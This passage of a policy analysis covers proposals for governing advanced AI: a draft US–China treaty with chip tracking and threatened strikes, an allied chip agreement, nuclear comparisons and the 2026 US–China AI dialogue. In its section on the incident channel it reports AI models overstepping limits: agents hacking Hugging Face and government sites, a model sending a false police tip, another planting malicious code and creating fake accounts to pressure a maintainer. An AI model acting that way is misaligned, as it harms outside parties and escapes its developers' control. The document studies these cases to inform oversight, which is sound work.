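The true numbers are far lower, because most chips are in large data centres. But even a small remainder could be spread across many sites. If 5% of the chips in third countries were in groups of 50 on average, inspectors would have to find 3,600 groups. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, monitors just over 700 facilities worldwide. The upper limits also rise with the stock of chips, which tripled in 2025.

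Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they can reveal one with 1,000, and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For small sites, their proposal relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, police work and interviews with technicians. Only the local government can do most of this, so American intelligence would need French help to find two racks of servers in an office in Lyon, even though it can watch the campus in Abu Dhabi from above.

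Medium-sized sites are a problem too, because a developer can divide a training run among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres. Each would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centres have that much power. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

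### What happens as training needs less compute

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, close to the rate that explains DeepSeek's falling costs. Inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips equally fast to keep the same control over what people can build. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after two and a half. After that, ordinary computers would start to matter.

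Scher and colleagues published the treaty text a year ago. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, a developer who stayed within the 10²⁴ limit in late 2026 could train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ calculations at the time of publication.

They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and think a few hundred of them may be essential, so interviews and employment checks could cover most of the important people, though about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

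A research ban needs more countries to join than a limit on chips does. A university group in Toronto with no large cluster could publish a method that halves the cost of training for everyone. AI systems that do research themselves would make enforcement even harder, because inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on.

### Countries that stay out

Members of the treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to a country outside it. They could also stop that country from renting chips abroad. If the country still tried to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate against the attacker. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters.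 The remaining members could still attack it afterwards if it resumed dangerous work.

Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, a reading that many governments would dispute. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in 2026 showed that data centres are vulnerable. But the UAE responded by considering sites inside mountains, and other governments could do the same.

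The threat of bombing would be credible against a small country with one large data-center campus, but much less so against Russia, India or France, which have nuclear weapons. Bombing also works only until someone copies the model's weights abroad. After that, destroying the chips that trained it changes little.

### The countries that make the chips

Tracking chips from the factory requires access to factories that neither power owns. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants can produce the generation that most AI chips use. Production also depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, memory from South Korea, and wafers, chemicals and other equipment from Japan.

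This concentration makes the treaty more practical, because a few teams of inspectors could count nearly every new chip. It also lets four governments block the treaty. The treaty would stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, but closing TSMC's plants would cut off the American companies that buy most of its AI chips, so Washington would probably have to negotiate.

Washington has already persuaded all four governments to help with its controls on exports to China, but the treaty would require the council's consent for any transfer of chip-making equipment, even between members, in case the buyer built factories and then withdrew. Beijing could therefore veto the sale of a Dutch machine to a plant in Arizona, and Washington could veto a sale to Shanghai, while the Dutch government would have no vote on either.

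Taiwan is the hardest case, since Beijing claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the United States and the agency. A similar agreement could solve the legal problem, but it does not explain why Taiwan would let Beijing help govern its chip industry, which gives other countries a reason to defend the island.

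A treaty of this kind therefore needs at least six governments to count new chips reliably. That is a small group by the standards of global diplomacy, but three times the size of a duopoly.

### Allies at the centre instead of China

Another way to choose the members is to start with the countries that control the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions, each of which could support the next. He begins with national rules for very large training runs. An international agency would then agree common standards and check that countries follow them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries that the agency had not approved. Finally, the United States, its allies and their leading companies would build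 frontier models together.

| | Draft treaty | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Continue frontier training under supervision |
| Core members | United States and China | United States and its allies |
| China's position | A veto equal to Washington's | Probably outside, with separate agreements later |
| Main threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ calculations | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶, rising over time |
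| Pressure on outsiders | No chips, then sanctions, then force | No large supplies of advanced chips |
| Chip-making countries | Ordinary members unless the council admits them | Essential members |

Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage. His chip agreement needs active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already cooperate on export controls. Cutting off a country's chip supply is also a more believable penalty than bombing, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country that cannot buy new ones falls behind without anyone attacking it.

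Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, Chinese chip-making and methods that need less compute, and that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it. In 2024 he described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI's later median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up more than a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. He also assumes that frontier training will keep needing much more compute. He says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across scattered sites changed that.

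The larger gap in Belfield's design is that it leaves out China. Belfield's group could slow a new laboratory in Riyadh by withholding chips, but it could not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights that the laboratory could download. The draft treaty would reach those companies through the Chinese government. Belfield's design is thus better at controlling who can buy chips, while the treaty is better at controlling which models people can copy. However, the treaty gives no vote to the other governments that Belfield's design relies on.

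Belfield leaves room for an agreement with Beijing once the allied project exists. The project could show Chinese officials its risk assessments and let them verify that it had no secret training runs. This order would let Washington negotiate from a stronger position, but it would leave Chinese laboratories unrestricted in the meantime, and he expects the whole process to take years or decades.

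### What an unequal pair can agree

The draft treaty gives Washington and Beijing equal vetoes even though the United States has about seven times as much compute. Scher and Thiergart explore this imbalance in a fictional scenario in which an American company builds a system in early 2026 that can do almost any remote job. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China fears that the system will rapidly design even better AI systems. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Nearly all the monitoring takes place in the United States, because China has few chips to inspect. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

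The 80% in the story is not far from the 72% that Epoch AI measured. A one-sided agreement is at least logical, since inspectors should go where the chips are. But in the story China gets it only by threatening war, and the United States gets little in return except peace. Without that threat, American politicians would find such terms very hard to accept. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that Washington may not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security keep other countries far enough behind.

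A common limit on training would be easier to defend in public, but its effect depends on where the two sides set it. A ceiling of 10²⁶ calculations would restrict American companies but would not affect DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would restrict both sides, though the United States would still give up more. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

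The two governments could also write the inequality into the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of limits that made countries scrap existing ships. That treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and five to Britain. It held for more than a decade, but Japan resented the ratio, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free to build after 1936. China might similarly resent a ratio for AI chips.

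The two sides could exchange different concessions instead of agreeing on a ratio. China might ask for chips and some inspection of American laboratories in return for checks on its open models. Such a bargain would be far smaller than the draft treaty and would do nothing about third countries.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The belief that two rivals can restrain everyone else comes largely from nuclear history. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison explains that each superpower would have liked to be the only one with the bomb, but preferred having one nuclear rival to having several. Both enemies therefore gained by cooperating to stop other countries from getting it.

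*The Path to AI Arms Control* recounts that in 1946 the United States proposed to hand its nuclear weapons to a United Nations authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later. The nuclear powers that joined promised not to pass weapons to anyone, and suppliers agreed to sell nuclear material only under IAEA inspection. The superpowers also acted separately. The United States promised to defend its allies so that they would not want their own bombs.

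Allison notes that President John F. Kennedy predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s and that there are nine today. The difference doesn't measure what the treaty achieved, because Kennedy's forecast may have been too high. Besides the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, four countries have obtained the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a weapon in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions, and the sanctions that followed have not made it disarm.

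The nuclear system survived these failures because a new nuclear state does not automatically create others. After North Korea built a bomb, anyone else who wanted one still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues set a much stricter standard for superintelligence, which they think nobody can be allowed to build even once. Controls on open models cannot tolerate a single failure either, because once a laboratory publishes a dangerous model, everyone with enough chips to run it can download it the same day.

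The nuclear comparison works better for training. Belfield likens a cluster of AI chips to a uranium enrichment plant, since both are large, expensive and hard to hide. Chips may even be easier to control, because many steps in making them have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59. But the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability falls threefold every year, and the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Allison thinks the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities.

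Countries that gave up the bomb received benefits in return, including help with nuclear power and, for many, American protection. The draft treaty would similarly offer its members access to AI. They would have to trust that access to last, which became harder after Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026. Because of that order, a government may want its own AI laboratory before it signs the treaty.

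## What the 2026 US–China dialogue covers

The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing were far more modest than the draft treaty. By early December they had produced a dialogue, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a spoken understanding about military AI. Neither government had announced any limit on what its laboratories may build or publish.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

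After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent described his protocol for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, its study of the agencies involved.

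In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their teams' AI exchange as part of wider trade consultations. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and that he had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

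Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The next exchange on AI was due in November. Two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump said after the meeting on 19 November that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The two are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

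### Two versions of the September agreement

The two governments described their September agreement in separate texts. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", puts the next exchange "in November 2026", and lists the dialogue seventh among eight outcomes.

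According to Berkowitz, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text never uses it. For now the difference is only in name, because Trump uses the term for AI in general. If American officials adopted the draft treaty's narrower meaning, China would treat a break-in by an ordinary coding model as an "AI incident", but the United States would not treat it as an "SI incident".

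The two sides also differ on what the dialogue is for. Bessent has named several subjects, whereas China's public summary lists only risks, benefits and incidents. Foreign minister Wang Yi said both leaders had agreed to Xi's aim of preventing misuse (Guangming Online, 2026, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*). Guo said on 28 September that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing therefore presents the talks as part of a wider system that includes other countries.

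China may also want the talks partly for their own sake. In the earlier round, Chinese officials seemed to treat AI much as they had treated climate change, as a subject that could help stabilise the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans treated it more as a national security issue. A government that mainly wants stable relations can count a friendly meeting as a success even if no laboratory changes its practices.

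### What the two sides have discussed

Most of what is known about the agenda comes from American officials. Before the New York meeting, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). After the summit, Bessent said later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. On 10 November he added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

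The most specific result concerns weapons. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

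Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement after the talks included the understanding. It goes further than the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would be harder to check, because armed forces make far more decisions about conventional weapons than nuclear ones, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a person approved a particular decision.

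The subjects known so far cover only part of what the two governments could do:

| Source of risk | What the governments could require | What they are known to have raised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control during development | Secure test environments, incident reports, limits on training | Testing before release, warnings about incidents, possibly a response to uncontrollable agents |
| Misuse of hosted models | Checks on customers, monitoring, closing of accounts | Monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, self-policing by laboratories |
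| Misuse of downloaded models | A test before anyone publishes weights | Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state actors, with no announced rule on weights |
| Military accidents | Written limits on autonomous weapons | A spoken understanding on human involvement |

The dialogue does not cover limits on development because both leaders' positions make them difficult. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. At the White House later that month, Xi called for safeguards, but Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*), saying he wanted to preserve the American lead. Trump's November remark about joint guardrails was friendlier, but he committed to nothing specific.

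Neither September text mentions open weights. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Washington can pursue that policy without China's cooperation, but the policy would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of its next model.

There are signs that Beijing might discuss restrictions under certain conditions. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for the talks. In it, CCTV asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from commercial competition. It also said Washington should prove its rules work on American companies, and subject them to outside audits, before asking China to restrict the release of models. The Center for American Progress also cites a Chinese proposal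 for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of abilities that could cause serious harm. A broadcaster's post is weak evidence of what Xi would accept, but an agreement along those lines could include open models.

The two governments still disagree about chips and distillation outside the talks. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. The talks continued despite both disputes, which is encouraging, but they have not yet required either government to give up anything valuable.

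### The incident channel and the events of July 2026

Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes reports that officials have not said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, or what either side should do after one. Three incidents from July, before the channel existed, give some idea of how the two governments could have used it.

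That month, according to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI ran the agents and Hugging Face ran the systems they entered, so the two companies were better placed than either government to notice the hack first. The most urgent warning therefore only had to pass from one American company to another.

A message to Beijing could still have been useful. Chinese laboratories publish their model weights on Hugging Face, and an intruder who altered those files could harm people in many countries. A warning through the channel might have prompted Moonshot or DeepSeek to check their files. But a public notice from Hugging Face would have reached both companies just as well, along with the French lab Mistral.

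Anthropic disclosed in July that its own internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), including actions on websites run by US government agencies. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

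The tip ended up as spam, so it did little harm, but the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. A line between governments doesn't help before the developer has noticed the problem. It would not have helped afterwards either, because the people who needed to know were in Philadelphia.

In the third case, the British government was probably the first to know. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The people who most needed a warning were the maintainer and anyone who might have installed the code. Britain is not part of the US–China channel, and its testers could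 contact the maintainer directly.

AI incidents can also affect third countries. In June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. A US–China channel would not have alerted the Australian government. Washington has other ways to contact Canberra, but the missing safeguard is a rule requiring the laboratory to report such an incident within a set time.

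All these models were American, and the incidents happened during training, testing or a company's internal use. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models before release would miss part of the problem, because testing was itself one of the dangerous stages. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests the more relevant subject of how to build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that actually contain the models.

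The channel would be most useful for preventing false accusations. If 700 AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing officials could easily mistake the accident for an attack by the US government. Christopher LaRoche raised this danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early. Both governments would have to accept that they are vulnerable, but they would not need to trust each other first.

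Earlier US–China hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two countries start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Using a hotline regularly for small matters would at least show whether the other side responds.

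The channel would be least useful for downloaded models. If a criminal runs GLM-5.3 privately, the Chinese government has nothing to report. The victim will usually know first, and may be in any country.

### Whether the governments can bind their firms

The US government showed in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw models within days. An agreement with China would require a more routine process, in which each government has officials who can judge which models are dangerous and make companies act on that judgement.

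The Asia Society finds that neither government has one body with both abilities. In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models, but its arrangements with laboratories are voluntary and it cannot block a release. The National Security Agency has far more influence but focuses more narrowly on cyber operations and intelligence. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. The Treasury leads the talks because Bessent also runs the trade negotiations, but it has little experience with AI and few staff to coordinate the other agencies.

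Politics has also disrupted the American testers. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while they set up the new testing framework. The pause was either short or incomplete, since CAISI published results on Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September.

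That framework uses a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models the government asks to examine before release. The administration has kept the rules secret despite demands from Congress and lawsuits to obtain them. Chinese open models are exempt, so American labs face more restrictions in their own market than Moonshot does.

The framework is hard to use in diplomacy because it is secret. American negotiators can hardly ask Beijing to match a standard they will not show, and Chinese officials cannot check that it binds OpenAI. An Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028 may meet part of CCTV's demand for outside audits.

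In China, at least eight bodies have some claim on AI policy, including the internet regulator, the ministries for industry and science, the security services and the army. None has clear authority to evaluate frontier risk. Beijing could order Moonshot to withhold a model, but someone would first have to determine that the model was dangerous, and it is unclear who would decide if the industry ministry and the security services disagreed.

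The premise that each government *could* bind its firms therefore still looks sound, but neither can yet bind them regularly to a technical standard that the other accepts. The high reach assumed for hosted models and laboratory accidents in the coverage formula reflects the powers the governments have in principle, and is higher than their reach in practice.

The Geneva talks of 2024 had a similar problem, though accounts differ on whose fault it was. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society says that both sides relied on generalists. Bessent and He have better access to their presidents than the Geneva delegates did, but they will need to bring people who have tested models.

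Asking laboratories to police themselves would avoid some of these difficulties, because they already have the experts. But OpenAI and Anthropic were largely policing themselves when their models hacked other organisations in July. Self-policing also gives up the main advantage of having governments in the talks, which is their power to compel companies to act.

### How much the talks should attempt

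MacCarthy and Schonander want only a technical exchange, in which officials and experts would regularly share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, including hacking, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Restrictions on releases might follow, but only after years of contact built some trust. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, is also doubtful about arms control for AI. He told the Brookings event covered by China Daily that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

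This kind of exchange is realistic, and it would help a laboratory that wants to be careful but does not know how. It would do much less for a laboratory that knows what to do but fears losing ground to a rival. That laboratory needs some assurance that its competitors will take the same precaution, and MacCarthy and Schonander deliberately exclude bargaining over such assurances.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further. He wants safety agreements to place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls, but keep them out of the talks. China would have to accept limits on its AI labs while the United States widened its lead in chips.

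China might accept if it feared an American accident enough. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably worries most about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. This is speculation, though it fits the July incidents, all of which involved American models.

The Center itself wants the governments to explore "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the most advanced development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for this in an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. Before the September talks, the Center proposed five results:

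- an emergency line for AI incidents
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing
- a promise to publish research on alignment and control, meaning methods for making models pursue the aims their developers intend and for containing them if they do not
- a joint presidential statement on loss of control

The emergency line is the only measure that clearly emerged. The two governments issued separate texts instead of a joint statement. The dialogue provides for further meetings, but neither government's description mentions pacing, a definition of the threat or shared research.

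Unlike the other proposals, the promise to publish safety research would reduce some of the risk from developers whom neither government can bind, because Mistral and G42 could use the results as easily as DeepSeek could.

Of these proposals, only a check on open weights would raise coverage much. The proposals differ more in how much of the covered risk they would remove. The table below uses the earlier invented example, in which coverage is 0.685 without a check on weights and 0.925 with one. The reductions are also invented and assume that binding rules achieve more than an exchange of advice.

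| Proposal | Risk within reach | Assumed reduction | Share of all risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | 0.685 | 10% | 0.07 |
| Slower development, affecting loss of control only | 0.475 | 50% | 0.24 |
| Constraints without a check on weights | 0.685 | 50% | 0.34 |
| Constraints with a check on weights | 0.925 | 50% | 0.46 |

Slower development might be more effective than the table indicates. Trailing developers learn from the leaders' models, so slowing the leaders could also delay dangerous open models.

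A technical exchange is much more likely to happen than any of the other three. Suppose the US demanded constraints and a check on weights, and a Chinese refusal would wreck the exchange. On these numbers, the demand would still remove more risk on average than the exchange alone if it had at least a 15% chance of success. It would need a chance of about 30% if the constraints removed only a quarter of the risk within reach. Someone who thinks Beijing would almost certainly refuse should therefore side with MacCarthy and Schonander, at least for now.

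The two approaches could also be taken in sequence. Neither government can enforce a check on weights until its officials can tell which models are dangerous, and a technical exchange might help them learn to do that. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a mix of expert channels, political oversight and narrow agreements, beginning with hacking and biological misuse. If open models keep trailing closed ones in hacking by as much as they have recently, they will match today's best closed models at it before that process is complete.
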